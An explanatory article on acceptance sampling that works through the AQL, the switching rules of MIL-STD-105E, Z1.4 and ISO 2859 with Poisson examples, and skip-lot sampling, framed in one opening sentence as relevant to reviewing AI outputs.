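# Switching rules in acceptance sampling, and their use for reviewing AI outputs

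## How a sample decides the fate of a batch

In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a random sample from a batch of goods, counts the defective items, and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on that count. Published tables set the sample size and the number of defective items at which the batch is rejected. The tables come with switching rules, which adjust the inspection to the supplier's record. A run of good batches leads to smaller samples, while repeated failures lead to a stricter test or an end to acceptance by sampling. The American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), the American standard known as Z1.4, lists data, records and administrative procedures among the method's uses. People reviewing an AI system's outputs face the same decision when there are too many to check one by one.

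### Lots and random samples

The standards call a batch a *lot*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains ISO 2859-1, the international counterpart of Z1.4. The final draft of its current edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), defines a lot as an amount of product, material or service "constituted under essentially the same conditions". This matters because the customer will apply conclusions from one lot to the next, which makes sense only if the same process produced them all. ISO therefore tells users to apply the standard separately to each supplier and each production process. The supplier (the standards say "producer") is whoever makes the items and can change their quality. A *defective item* is one that fails a stated requirement; ISO now prefers "non-conforming item" because "defect" has a legal meaning in product liability disputes.

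Examining a sample carefully can give a more accurate picture of a batch than checking every item, though full inspection is sometimes necessary, for instance when a single dangerous fault is intolerable. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2017), an introduction to the series of standards, lists several weaknesses of full inspection. It is very laborious without automatic equipment, and it can become superficial when money and staff are short. Tired inspectors accept some borderline items they should reject and reject some they should accept. If the test destroys the item, full inspection destroys the entire batch.

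The sample has to be random, meaning that the inspector picks items without regard to their quality, and its size has to be calculated. A common shortcut is to inspect a fixed percentage of each lot, but ISO advises against this because the risks are unknown and may be too high. Suppose 2% of a supplier's output is defective, and a customer inspects 5% of every lot and accepts the lot only if the sample contains no defective items. A lot of 100 gives a sample of 5 and passes with a probability of 0.90 (0.98 to the fifth power). A lot of 2,000 gives a sample of 100, and the probability falls to 0.13. The strength of the test depends mainly on the number of items in the sample, and much less on the share of the lot they make up.

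### A sampling plan and its operating characteristic curve

A *sampling plan* consists of a sample size and a rule for accepting the lot. In the simplest plans, the customer accepts the lot if the number of defective items in the sample does not exceed a fixed limit, called the *acceptance number*.

Take a supplier who delivers lots of 2,000 items to a customer who has set a limit of 1% defective. In the tables of the American military standard, *MIL-STD-105E*, lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items at the usual inspection level have the code letter K, which stands for a sample of 125. The example then has three plans:

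- normal inspection, the starting plan, takes 125 items with an acceptance number of 3;
- tightened inspection, which follows rejections, takes 125 items with an acceptance number of 2;
- reduced inspection, which a good record can earn, takes 50 items with an acceptance number of 1.

The acceptance number is as high as 3, which is 2.4% of 125 and more than twice the limit, because the number of defective items varies by chance from sample to sample. If a process has a true defect rate of 1%, a sample of 125 contains 1.25 defective items on average, but about 36% of samples contain two or more. With an acceptance number of 1, the customer would send back more than a third of the lots from a supplier who was exactly at the limit.

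The probability of acceptance follows from the Poisson distribution, a formula for counts of rare events. For a sample of *n* items, a true defect rate *p* and an acceptance number *c*, it is

P(accept) = e^(−np) × [1 + np + (np)²/2! + … + (np)^c/c!]

At a defect rate of 2%, the expected number of defective items in the sample is 125 × 0.02 = 2.5. The probabilities of finding none, one, two or three are then 0.082, 0.205, 0.257 and 0.214, which add up to 0.76. The formula approximates the exact binomial calculation, and in this example the two results differ by less than 0.01. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the full text of MIL-STD-105E, uses the formula for samples of more than 80 items at limits like this one.

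| True defect rate | Normal inspection accepts | Tightened inspection accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 2% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 3% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Each column can be plotted as an *operating characteristic curve*, with the defect rate along the bottom and the probability of acceptance up the side. A perfect test would accept every batch up to the limit and reject every batch beyond it, so its curve would drop vertically at the limit. Real curves slope, and smaller samples give gentler slopes.

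Under the reduced plan, the probability of finding at most one defective item among 50 is about 0.91 at a defect rate of 1%, 0.74 at 2% and 0.56 at 3%. More lots than this pass under the American military standard, because its reduced plans can leave a gap between the acceptance number and the number at which the customer rejects the lot. If the count falls in the gap, the customer accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection with the next one. The second edition of the international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* of 1999, closed the gap by changing the reduced plans, so an ISO plan may have a different acceptance number from the American plan for the same lots.

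Because the curve slopes, the customer can make two kinds of mistake. The *supplier's risk* is the probability that the customer rejects a lot of acceptable quality. At a defect rate of exactly 1%, it is about 4% under normal inspection and 13% under tightened inspection. The *consumer's risk* is the probability that the customer accepts a lot of unsatisfactory quality. ISO usually sets this risk at 10% and finds the defect rate at which a lot has that chance of being accepted, which is about 5.3% for the normal plan and 4.3% for the tightened plan. Under the normal plan, the defect rate must therefore be about five times the 1% limit before the customer has a 90% chance of rejecting the lot, so the limit doesn't keep out nearly everything worse than 1%.

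### What the acceptance quality limit means

The 1% in the example is the *acceptance quality limit* (AQL), the worst average defect rate that the customer will tolerate over a continuing series of lots. Z1.4 and the ISO draft both warn that setting an AQL does not make it a desirable level of quality, and that the concept applies only within a *sampling scheme*. A sampling scheme is a set of plans with rules for switching between them and for stopping.

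The second warning follows from the shape of the normal plan's curve, which runs smoothly through 1%, and a supplier at 1.5% still has 88% of lots accepted. The AQL works as a limit only because accumulated rejections lead to stricter treatment. A supplier whose average is worse than the AQL will probably be moved to tightened inspection and, if the process doesn't improve, will probably lose acceptance by sampling as well. According to ISO's introduction to the series, suppliers need an average much lower than the AQL to be reasonably sure of acceptance. In the example, a supplier at 0.5% has about one lot in 250 rejected under normal inspection, compared with one in 26 for a supplier at the AQL.

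Until 2003, AQL stood for "acceptable quality level" in the American standard, Z1.4. The American Society for Quality (ASQ) changed the name and now discourages the old one, which sounded like permission to deliver a certain share of defective items. Z1.4 states that an AQL gives the supplier no right to knowingly supply any defective item.

Even standards bodies misread the AQL. In *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a post on the new ISO edition, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) explains an AQL of 1% as a rule that a lot may contain no more than one defective item in 100. Inspection by sample cannot enforce such a rule. A lot of 2,000 with 40 defective items has twice the defects the rule allows, yet it passes normal inspection about three times in four. ISO's own introduction is also loose, since it defines the AQL as the worst tolerable quality "in a lot". The definition in Z1.4, which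 refers to the average of a process over a continuing series of lots, is the one that fits the arithmetic.

The customer can't judge how much protection a plan gives from the AQL alone, and has to look at the plan's curve. ISO's introduction mentions a plan for small lots, with an AQL of 1.5%, that takes eight items and accepts the lot only if all eight are good. A supplier with exactly 1.5% defective items would have about 11% of its lots rejected under this plan. A supplier with 10% defective items would still get 43% of its lots accepted.

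All of this assumes a series of lots. According to ISO's introduction, the series should have at least ten lots of similar size for the switching rules to work properly. A separate standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers isolated lots and starts from the quality level that the customer wants to reject.

### Why one fixed plan is not enough

Suppose the customer applies the normal plan to every lot and never changes it, and the supplier's process slips from 1% defective to 2% and stays there. Out of every 100 lots, the customer now rejects 24 and accepts 76, and the accepted lots contain about 3,000 defective items. Because the same process made all the lots, which ones are accepted is mostly luck, and they are hardly better than the rejected ones. Inspecting every item in the rejected lots and replacing the defective ones lowers the average defect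 rate across all lots, but only to about 1.5% (2% × 0.76), which is still well over the limit.

The customer could adopt the tightened plan permanently, applying it to honest and careless suppliers alike, regardless of their past results. At a 2% defect rate, this would raise the rejection rate from 24% to 46%, which a supplier would find hard to ignore. But a supplier exactly at the limit would lose 13 lots in 100, and one with a 0.5% defect rate would lose between two and three.

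A larger sample would separate them better. Suppose the customer wants to accept 95% of lots when the process is at 1% and only 10% when it is at 2%. By the same Poisson arithmetic, this requires a sample of about 1,240 items with an acceptance number of 18, which is ten times the original sample and more than half of each lot.

The supplier's record provides more evidence at no extra cost. Five consecutive lots under normal inspection include 625 sampled items. A supplier with a 1% defect rate passes all five lots with a probability of 0.82. The probability drops to 0.25 at a 2% defect rate and to less than 0.03 at 3%. A fixed plan ignores these past results. A scheme with switching rules uses them to tighten inspection after repeated rejections and relax it after a long good run, so the stricter plan applies mainly to suppliers with poor results. A careful supplier can still end up on tightened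 inspection by chance, but this is much more likely for a supplier with a 2% defect rate.

ISO also intends the scheme to motivate the supplier through "the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". ISO acknowledges in the introduction that sampling has little effect on the quality of the lot under inspection. Any improvement has to come from the supplier's process, and an inspector who catches mistakes can even tempt the supplier to leave quality to the inspector.

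### From wartime tables to the 2026 edition

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out much of the theory at Bell Laboratories before the Second World War. During the war the US Army used the approach in tables for inspecting ordnance, and the military's tables later became MIL-STD-105. Quality Magazine dates its revisions, lettered A to E, to 1950, 1958, 1961, 1963 and 1989. The 1963 version, *MIL-STD-105D*, already had separate tables for normal, tightened and reduced inspection, and ISO (1974) kept this arrangement in its first international version, ISO 2859. The Department of Defense declared the 1989 revision unsuitable for goods with only a few defects per million, because its smallest AQL is 0.01%, or 100 per million.

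Civilian buyers adopted the military tables so widely that the Department could eventually give them up. In February 1995 it cancelled MIL-STD-105E and referred future buyers to the civilian standard Z1.4 (EverySpec, *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)*, 1995). The 2003 edition of Z1.4 kept almost all the military tables and procedures. Apart from the AQL's new name and definition, its main substantive change was to the rule for stopping inspection.

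ISO has revised its version more freely. The 1999 edition introduced a new procedure for moving to reduced inspection. The third edition adds skip-lot sampling, under which the customer accepts some randomly chosen lots without inspecting them. It also replaces the printed curves for individual plans with methods for constructing them.

Accounts conflict about when that edition appeared. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, a column dated 10 April, Vandenbemden (2026), a member of ASQ's standards committee, reported that the final draft had won approval in December 2025 but that ISO's editors had introduced errors that needed correction before publication. ISO's catalogue entry for the standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), gives a publication date in January. The catalogue is the better authority on the date, and the opening pages of the published text, ISO's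 *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), show that somebody edited the draft. The introduction now gives the correct number of annexes, six instead of five, and no longer restricts the standard to a "single" quality characteristic. It is unclear whether these changes cover the errors Vandenbemden had in mind.

Z1.4 has not yet been revised to match the ISO standard. Vandenbemden expected work on the revision to begin once the ISO standard was out, but ASQ (2018) still lists the 2003 text, reaffirmed in 2018, as the current edition. An American buyer and a European one can therefore both cite an AQL of 1% but work from rules that differ in their reduced plans and in whether they allow a lot to go uninspected.

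## The rules for tightening, relaxing and stopping inspection

Every supplier starts on normal inspection. The customer needs only a lot-by-lot record of the results and very little statistics to apply the switching rules. The last step is to stop accepting lots by sampling, which the standards call *discontinuation*.

Under MIL-STD-105D, the 1963 military standard, inspection stays at its current level until a rule requires a change. The rules apply separately to each class of defect, so a supplier can be on tightened inspection for serious defects and reduced inspection for minor ones at the same time.

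Some changes also need a decision by the *responsible authority*, the person or organisation in charge of the sampling. ISO allows this to be the supplier, the customer or an independent certification body. Two of these parties can agree in writing to divide its functions.

### Tightened inspection and the way back

As soon as the customer rejects a second lot within five consecutive lots, the supplier moves from normal to tightened inspection, starting with the next lot. The 1963 wording was "2 out of 5", which a reader could take to mean that the customer waits for the fifth lot before deciding. MIL-STD-105E, the 1989 revision, clarified this with "2 out of 2, 3, 4, or 5".

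A rejection therefore counts against the supplier for only the next four lots. If lots 1 and 5 are rejected, the supplier moves to tightened inspection, but if lots 1 and 6 are rejected, the supplier stays on normal inspection. Brown and Rutemiller use this rule in their mathematical model of the scheme in *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*, where four acceptances after a rejection restore a clean record.

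A supplier returns to normal inspection after five consecutive acceptances under the tightened plan, which in the running example allows two defective items in the sample instead of three. A rejection resets the count to zero. The probability of five acceptances in a row is 0.88 for a supplier with 0.5% defective items, 0.49 at 1%, and just under 0.05 at 2%.

### Why resubmitted lots do not count

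MIL-STD-105D allows a supplier to resubmit a rejected lot only after every item has been re-examined and the defective ones removed or repaired. The responsible authority then decides whether the lot gets normal or tightened inspection, and whether the inspector looks for all types of defect or only those that caused the rejection.

The second result decides what happens to that lot, but it does not enter the supplier's record. The switching rules use only results from *original inspection*, the first inspection of a lot, because the record is meant to be evidence about the process that will make the next lot. The result for a lot that somebody has sorted by hand is mainly evidence of how well they sorted it.

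If a supplier on tightened inspection has a process that makes 3% defective items, the chance that five new lots all pass is about 1 in 600. But if resubmitted lots counted, the supplier could remove the defective items from five rejected lots, offer them again and return to normal inspection without changing the process. Counting resubmitted lots could also be unfair to the supplier, because a single bad lot that failed twice would count as two rejections and bring on tightened inspection by itself.

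### Earning reduced inspection under the American rules

MIL-STD-105D sets four conditions for moving from normal to reduced inspection, and Z1.4 inherited them:

- the last ten lots were all on normal inspection, and the customer accepted every one of them on original inspection;
- the total number of defective items in those ten samples does not exceed a *limit number*, which the customer looks up in a table;
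- production is running at a steady rate;
- the responsible authority considers reduced inspection desirable.

The rule includes a limit number because ten acceptances in a row are weak evidence of good quality. In the example, a supplier exactly at the 1% limit would have ten lots in a row accepted about two times in three. The ten samples together contain 1,250 items, for which the table allows at most 7 defective items, or 0.56%. A supplier at 1% would average 12.5 defective items and has only about a 7% chance of meeting both conditions in the first ten lots, compared with about 70% for a supplier at 0.5%. The customer can distinguish the two suppliers far better by pooling the ten samples than by judging each one separately.

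Brown and Rutemiller worked through a similar case with an AQL of 1.5% and samples of 50, where the limit number is 3 defective items in 500. They calculated that a supplier exactly at the AQL whose last ten lots had all passed would meet the limit only 9% of the time. So reduced inspection is meant for suppliers whose defect rate is well below the AQL.

If the total is too high after ten lots, each new lot replaces the oldest one in the total. The supplier qualifies as soon as the latest ten lots meet the limit, provided the customer has not rejected any of them. For very small samples, the table gives no limit for ten lots, so the customer has to add up the results of a longer run. Customers who use *double sampling*, in which an unclear first sample leads to a second one, have to include the defective items from both samples in the total.

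The fourth condition changed between editions. In the 1963 edition, the decision belonged to the responsible authority, which the contract or another governing document had to designate. MIL-STD-105E, the 1989 edition, requires only that "reduced inspection is considered desirable" and doesn't say by whom. It leaves the sampling to the contractor's own written procedures, which a government representative may review, so the contractor seems to make this judgement. It also warns that when a contractor has "accepted" a lot under the plans, this does not mean the Government has accepted it.

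### The ISO switching score

The 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1 replaces the limit number with a running count called the *switching score*. The customer starts the score at zero when normal inspection begins and updates it after each lot. The supplier qualifies for reduced inspection when the score reaches 30, but production must still be steady and the responsible authority must still consent.

The number of points depends on the plan's acceptance number:

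| Acceptance number | Points for a good lot | What counts as a good lot | Lots needed to reach 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 3 | The lot would also have passed at an AQL one step stricter | 10 |
| 0 or 1 | 2 | The lot passed | 15 |

Any lot that isn't good enough resets the score to zero, even if the customer accepted it. The AQLs in the tables form a fixed series, and the next step below 1% is 0.65%. In the example, the plan for 0.65% also uses a sample of 125 items but has an acceptance number of 2. A lot with up to two defective items therefore earns three points, and ten such lots in a row earn 30. A lot with three defective items passes normal inspection but resets the score to zero.

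Plans with an acceptance number of 0 leave no room for a stricter count on the same sample, since a sample can't have fewer than zero defective items, and plans with an acceptance number of 1 leave very little. Under these plans every accepted lot earns points, but only two, so the supplier needs a run of 15. The longer run makes up for the weaker test. A supplier with 10% defective items can easily pass the eight-item plan for small lots once, but passing it 15 times in a row would require 120 consecutive good items, and the chance of that is about three in a million.

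Suppliers qualify for the lighter plan somewhat more easily under the ISO score than under the American limit number. By the Poisson arithmetic, a supplier with 0.5% defective items has a 77% chance of reaching a score of 30 in the first ten lots, compared with a 70% chance of qualifying under the American rule. For a supplier exactly at the quality limit the difference is larger, 24% compared with 7%. The ISO rule is simpler for the customer, because it needs no table of limit numbers and no total over ten samples, but it gives the lighter plan to more suppliers who are only just good enough.

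### Losing reduced inspection

Under MIL-STD-105D, any of four events returns the supplier to normal inspection: the customer rejects a lot, the customer accepts a lot whose defect count falls in a gap between two numbers in the plan, production becomes irregular or delayed, or "other conditions" warrant the change. The last of these leaves room for judgement.

The gap lies between the acceptance number and the rejection number, which in the example's reduced plan are 1 and 4:

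- with no defective items or one, the customer accepts the lot and keeps reduced inspection;
- with two or three, the customer accepts the lot but inspects the next one under the normal plan;
- with four or more, the customer rejects the lot and goes back to normal inspection.

The gap separates the decision about the lot from the decision about the supplier. Two defective items among 50 are weak evidence against a lot of 2,000, and sending the whole lot back would often be a mistake, but they are a good reason to take a larger sample next time. With a defect rate of 2%, about 25% of samples fall in the gap and only 2% lead to rejection, so nearly all the warnings under reduced inspection come from accepted lots. ISO's second edition closed the gap, so a lot that passes under its reduced plan no longer ends reduced inspection.

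The supplier needs at least ten lots to earn reduced inspection but can lose it after one, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the customer wrongly ends reduced inspection for a good supplier, the inspector examines 75 more items per lot for a while. If the customer wrongly continues it for a supplier whose process has deteriorated, bad lots go through on a sample of 50. Each of these small samples also provides little information, so waiting for several bad results before reacting would take too long.

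In the 1963 standard, the rule for earning reduced inspection counts only lots "on normal inspection", but the rule for tightening has no such restriction. Read literally, the tightening rule counts a lot rejected under reduced inspection as the first of the two rejections needed for tightening. One more rejection within the next four lots would then move the supplier from the lightest plan to the strictest.

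### Which changes are compulsory

The draft of the current ISO edition calls tightened inspection and discontinuation "an automatic protection" for the customer, and describes reduced inspection as an incentive at the discretion of the responsible authority. The draft also lists the clauses that leave a decision to the authority, including those on the start of inspection, the move from normal to reduced inspection, discontinuation, and skip-lot sampling, under which some lots go uninspected. The list omits the move to tightened inspection and the return from it, which depend only on inspection results. It also omits the loss of reduced inspection, although this can also result from irregular production or "other conditions", a clause that calls for judgement.

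A customer who is also the responsible authority can therefore refuse reduced inspection indefinitely, however good the supplier's record is. But no customer may waive tightened inspection, even if the supplier is an old friend or the factory urgently needs the parts. The standards also protect the supplier by requiring a return to normal inspection after five acceptances under the tightened plan, even if the customer still has doubts.

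### When acceptance by sampling stops

Published summaries give different rules for discontinuation, partly because the rule has changed. In the 1963 text, MIL-STD-105D, sampling "should be discontinued" when ten consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection, though the responsible authority may set another number. This rule counts every lot on tightened inspection, whether it was accepted or rejected. To leave tightened inspection in time, the supplier needs five consecutive acceptances within the ten lots, and two rejections can prevent that, for example at lots 5 and 10.

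Under MIL-STD-105E (1989), sampling "shall be discontinued" when the customer has rejected five lots, not necessarily consecutive, during a single period of tightened inspection. This edition made stopping a requirement, where it had been a recommendation, and removed the responsible authority's option to choose a different number.

ISO's 1999 edition also uses a count of five rejected lots, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart on a website for quality inspectors, gives the rule correctly. The site's companion chart for the American standards, *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, wrongly stops inspection when "5 consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection", which mixes the 1963 way of counting with the 1989 number. It also leaves out the limit number and the gap. Z1.4 changed its stopping rule in 2003, so anyone with a contract under that standard should use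 the clause in the current edition, not an older summary.

The difference between the rules matters a good deal to suppliers. Suppose the customer has just put the supplier in the example on tightened inspection. The stay ends either with five consecutive acceptances or with discontinuation. Under the 1989 rule, the supplier reaches discontinuation only by failing five times to complete a run of five acceptances. If *p* is the probability of passing one tightened lot, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*⁵, and the probability of discontinuation is

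P(stopped) = (1 − p⁵)⁵

At a defect rate of 1%, *p* is 0.868 and *p*⁵ is 0.494, so (1 − *p*⁵)⁵ is 0.506⁵, or about 3%. The 1963 rule requires a run of five within ten lots, which has probability *p*⁵ × [1 + 5(1 − *p*)]. The table compares the results with what would happen if a customer followed the mistaken chart.

| True defect rate | Stopped under the 1963 rule | Stopped under the 1989 rule | Stopped under the mistaken chart |
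|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | under 0.1% | 12% |
| 1% | 18% | 3% | 51% |
| 2% | 84% | 78% | 95% |
| 3% | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

The 1989 rule distinguishes between suppliers better than the 1963 rule. It stops far fewer of those exactly at the limit and almost as many of those at twice the limit. It can also stop very poor suppliers sooner, after five straight rejections, whereas the 1963 rule always takes ten lots. Under the chart's version, a single rejection in the first five lots would be enough to stop a supplier, because the supplier could no longer complete the run of five in time.

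The 1963 standard also did not specify what should happen after the supplier had improved the process. For their model, Brown and Rutemiller therefore assumed that the customer would inspect every item in the next ten lots and then resume normal inspection. MIL-STD-105E is stricter. Sampling may resume only after corrective action, and it resumes on tightened inspection, so the supplier still has to qualify for normal inspection. ISO also requires the responsible authority to agree that the correction is likely to work.

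### One series of lots through every stage

The following invented series applies the rules of MIL-STD-105E to the running example, with samples of 125 items, or 50 under reduced inspection.

| Lot | Inspection | Defective items in sample | Result | Record after this lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 | Accept | 1 acceptance |
| 2 | Normal | 3 | Accept | 2 acceptances |
| 3 | Normal | 0 | Accept | 3 acceptances |
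| 4 | Normal | 1 | Accept | 4 acceptances |
| 5 | Normal | 0 | Accept | 5 acceptances |
| 6 | Normal | 1 | Accept | 6 acceptances |
| 7 | Normal | 1 | Accept | 7 acceptances |
| 8 | Normal | 0 | Accept | 8 acceptances |
| 9 | Normal | 2 | Accept | 9 acceptances |
| 10 | Normal | 0 | Accept | 10 acceptances, but 9 defective items; the limit is 7 |
| 11 | Normal | 1 | Accept | Lots 2 to 11: still 9 defective items |
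| 12 | Normal | 0 | Accept | Lots 3 to 12: 6 defective items; **change to reduced** |
| 13 | Reduced | 0 | Accept | Reduced inspection continues |
| 14 | Reduced | 1 | Accept | Reduced inspection continues |
| 15 | Reduced | 2 | Accept | Count in the gap; **return to normal** |
| 16 | Normal | 1 | Accept | No recent rejections |
| 17 | Normal | 4 | Reject | First rejection |
| 18 | Normal | 2 | Accept | First rejection still counts |
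| 19 | Normal | 5 | Reject | Two rejections in three lots; **change to tightened** |
| 20 | Tightened | 2 | Accept | Run of 1 |
| 21 | Tightened | 3 | Reject | Run broken; 1 rejection on tightened |
| 22 | Tightened | 1 | Accept | Run of 1 |
| 23 | Tightened | 0 | Accept | Run of 2 |
| 24 | Tightened | 2 | Accept | Run of 3 |
| 25 | Tightened | 1 | Accept | Run of 4 |
| 26 | Tightened | 1 | Accept | Run of 5; **return to normal** |
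| 27 | Normal | 2 | Accept | No recent rejections |
| 28 | Normal | 4 | Reject | First rejection |
| 29 | Normal | 5 | Reject | Two rejections in two lots; **change to tightened** |
| 30 | Tightened | 3 | Reject | 1 rejection on tightened |
| 31 | Tightened | 4 | Reject | 2 rejections |
| 32 | Tightened | 2 | Accept | Run of 1; still 2 rejections |
| 33 | Tightened | 3 | Reject | 3 rejections |
| 34 | Tightened | 5 | Reject | 4 rejections |
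| 35 | Tightened | 3 | Reject | 5 rejections; **sampling stops** until the supplier corrects the process |
| 36 | Tightened | 0 | Accept | First lot after the correction; run of 1 |

The three defective items in lot 2 keep the supplier on full sampling for two extra lots, because the total stays above the limit number until lot 2 drops out of the last ten. The ISO score happens to give the same result here, falling from 3 to 0 at lot 2 and then rising by three points per lot to 30 at lot 12. The series assumes that production was steady throughout and that the responsible authority agreed to the lighter plan.

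The customer accepts lot 15 but withdraws the privilege of smaller samples, and four lots later the larger samples confirm a problem. Lot 21, with three defective items in its sample, would have passed under normal inspection, as would lots 30, 33 and 35. Without the stricter plan, the customer would have accepted four of the six lots from 30 to 35, even though all six samples together contain 20 defective items among 750, or 2.7%.

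The choice of stopping rule would have changed the outcome twice. Under the mistaken chart, inspection would have ended after lot 24, the fifth on tightened inspection, although the supplier was two lots away from earning a return to normal. Under the 1963 rule, the customer would have kept sampling after lot 35, because it was only the sixth lot of the second stay on tightened inspection. The customer would then have stopped after lot 39 unless five lots in a row had been accepted first.

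If everything goes well after the correction, normal inspection resumes with lot 41 and reduced inspection with lot 51.

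## Skipping whole batches

Reduced inspection, the lighter plan that a supplier with a good record can qualify for, still requires the customer to sample every lot. Often the main cost is the visit itself, because an inspector has to travel to the plant, set up equipment or send material to a laboratory. *Skip-lot sampling* reduces that cost by having the customer inspect only a randomly chosen fraction of the lots and accept the others uninspected, until an inspected lot fails.

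### From single items to lots

The method began with production lines whose output isn't divided into lots. Harold Dodge published a plan for such lines in 1943, now called CSP-1. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Laboratories paper, describes the steps. The inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row are good, then checks only a fraction *f* of later items. As soon as the inspector finds a defective item, full inspection resumes and the count restarts at zero.

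Suppose *i* is 100 and *f* is one in ten. In the long run, the inspector checks about 11% of production if the process makes 0.1% defective items, 23% at a defect rate of 1%, and 70% at 3%. If the inspector also replaces every defective item found, the average defect rate that reaches the customer is at most about 1.1%. This maximum, called the *average outgoing quality limit*, occurs when the process makes about 2.1% defective items. At higher defect rates, the inspector checks so much of production that fewer defective items reach the customer.

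These figures assume a process in *statistical control*. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. A supplier whose quality drops only while the inspector is sampling can do worse than the limit.

Dodge applied the method to lots in 1955. His first version, SkSP-1, treats each lot as a single item, which suits bulk materials. SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* describes skip-lot sampling as CSP-1 applied to a sequence of batches. Dodge and R. L. Perry then developed SkSP-2, which Perry analysed further in 1973. In SkSP-2 the customer judges each inspected lot by an ordinary sampling plan, such as a sample of 125 items with an acceptance number of 3. After *i* accepted lots in a row, the customer inspects only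 a fraction *f* of lots, and returns to inspecting every lot after the first rejection.

### How many lots the customer still inspects

Let *P* be the probability that the ordinary plan accepts a lot. The long-run results follow from dividing the series of lots into cycles. Each cycle starts when the customer begins to inspect every lot and ends with the rejection that stops the skipping.

1. Each attempt at a run of *i* acceptances succeeds with probability *P*^i, so the supplier needs 1/*P*^i attempts on average. All but the last attempt end in a rejection. Adding the rejection that later stops the skipping gives an average of 1/*P*^i rejections per cycle.
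2. An inspected lot fails with probability 1 − *P*. The customer therefore inspects an average of 1/[*P*^i(1 − *P*)] lots per cycle.
3. While skipping, the customer inspects an average of 1/(1 − *P*) lots before one fails, and skips (1 − *f*)/*f* lots for each lot inspected. The average number skipped per cycle is therefore (1 − *f*)/[*f*(1 − *P*)].

Dividing the inspected lots by all the lots in the cycle gives the fraction inspected:

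F = f / [f + (1 − f)P^i]

The customer rejects a lot only if it is inspected and fails, which happens to a share F(1 − *P*) of all lots. The customer accepts the rest:

P(accept) = 1 − F(1 − P) = [fP + (1 − f)P^i] / [f + (1 − f)P^i]

In the running example, with lots of 2,000, an AQL of 1% and the normal plan, suppose the customer inspects two lots in five after ten acceptances in a row. At a defect rate of 1%, *P* is 0.962 and *P*^10 is 0.677. The fraction of lots inspected is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.677), or about half.

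| True defect rate | Share of lots inspected | Accepted if every lot is inspected | Accepted with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41% | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 91% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 3% | over 99% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In the table, where each supplier's defect rate never changes, skipping seems to add almost no risk for the customer. A supplier with a 2% or 3% defect rate rarely gets through ten inspected lots without a rejection, so the customer inspects nearly every lot. The main risk is that a good supplier gets worse after the customer has started skipping its lots.

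### How long a decline goes unnoticed

*Skip-Lot Sampling* (Perry, 1990) evaluates skip-lot plans by their operating characteristic curves and by their *average run length*, which measures how quickly a plan detects a sudden shift in quality.

Suppose the supplier's defect rate jumps from 1% to 3% while the customer is inspecting two lots in five. Each lot has a 0.4 chance of being inspected, and an inspected lot now has a 0.52 chance of being rejected. The chance that any given lot is rejected and stops the skipping is therefore about 0.21, so the first rejection comes at about the fifth lot on average (1/0.206 = 4.8). Nearly four lots go through before it, about three uninspected and one that passed inspection, with about 230 defective items among them. If the customer had inspected every lot, the first rejection would have come at about the second lot on average, after about 56 defective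 items had gone through.

About one time in ten, the customer accepts ten or more lots that are 3% defective before rejecting any. A smaller drop in quality takes longer to detect. At 2% defective, the first rejection comes at the tenth lot on average, compared with the fourth when every lot is inspected.

The average wait for a rejection is 1/[*f*(1 − *P*)] lots, so halving the inspection frequency doubles it. If one lot in four is inspected, the first rejection after a jump to 3% takes about eight lots on average. The wait does not depend on *i*, the number of good lots required beforehand, so a longer qualifying run keeps out more mediocre suppliers but does not speed up detection once a supplier has qualified.

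### Qualifying under ISO 2859-3

ISO has a separate standard for skip-lot sampling, ISO 2859-3. It published the second edition in 2005 and confirmed it in 2024. The standard is meant for high-quality products from a supplier with "a satisfactory quality assurance system and effective quality controls". Both the supplier and each product have to qualify.

Because ten acceptances in a row are weak evidence of good quality, ISO uses a *qualification score*, which works like the switching score for reduced inspection but is harder to build up. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a manual for business software that applies the standard, gives the points. For plans with an acceptance number of 3 or more, they depend on whether the lot would also have passed at stricter AQLs. In the running example, the acceptance number falls from 3 to 2 when the AQL is one step stricter, and to 1 when it is two steps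 stricter. The points are then:

| Defective items among 125 | Result | Qualification score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Accept | Add 5 |
| 2 | Accept | Add 3 |
| 3 | Accept | Reset to zero |
| 4 or more | Reject | Reset to zero |

The product qualifies when the customer has accepted at least ten consecutive lots and the score has reached 50 within the last 20 lots. Ten lots are enough if no sample contains more than one defective item, but a supplier whose samples always contained two would need 17. The chance of qualifying in the first ten lots is about 25% for a supplier at 0.5% defective and about 1% for a supplier at the AQL. Both would have a much better chance of earning reduced inspection in that time.

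Plans with low acceptance numbers are scored differently. With an acceptance number of 0, each accepted lot earns three points, so the supplier again needs 17 lots. Because reduced inspection provides less evidence per lot, IFS lowers the points from five to three and from three to one.

The score was new in 2005. The British Standards Institution's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes Specification for skip-lot procedures* (1993), the British version of the previous edition, instead used tables of minimum cumulative sample sizes and acceptance numbers.

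### Three states and the moves between them

Under ISO 2859-3 a product is always in one of three states:

- In State 1, the customer inspects every lot under the ordinary switching rules.
- In State 2, the customer inspects a random fraction of lots.
- In State 3, the customer has interrupted the skipping and inspects every lot again for a short trial period.

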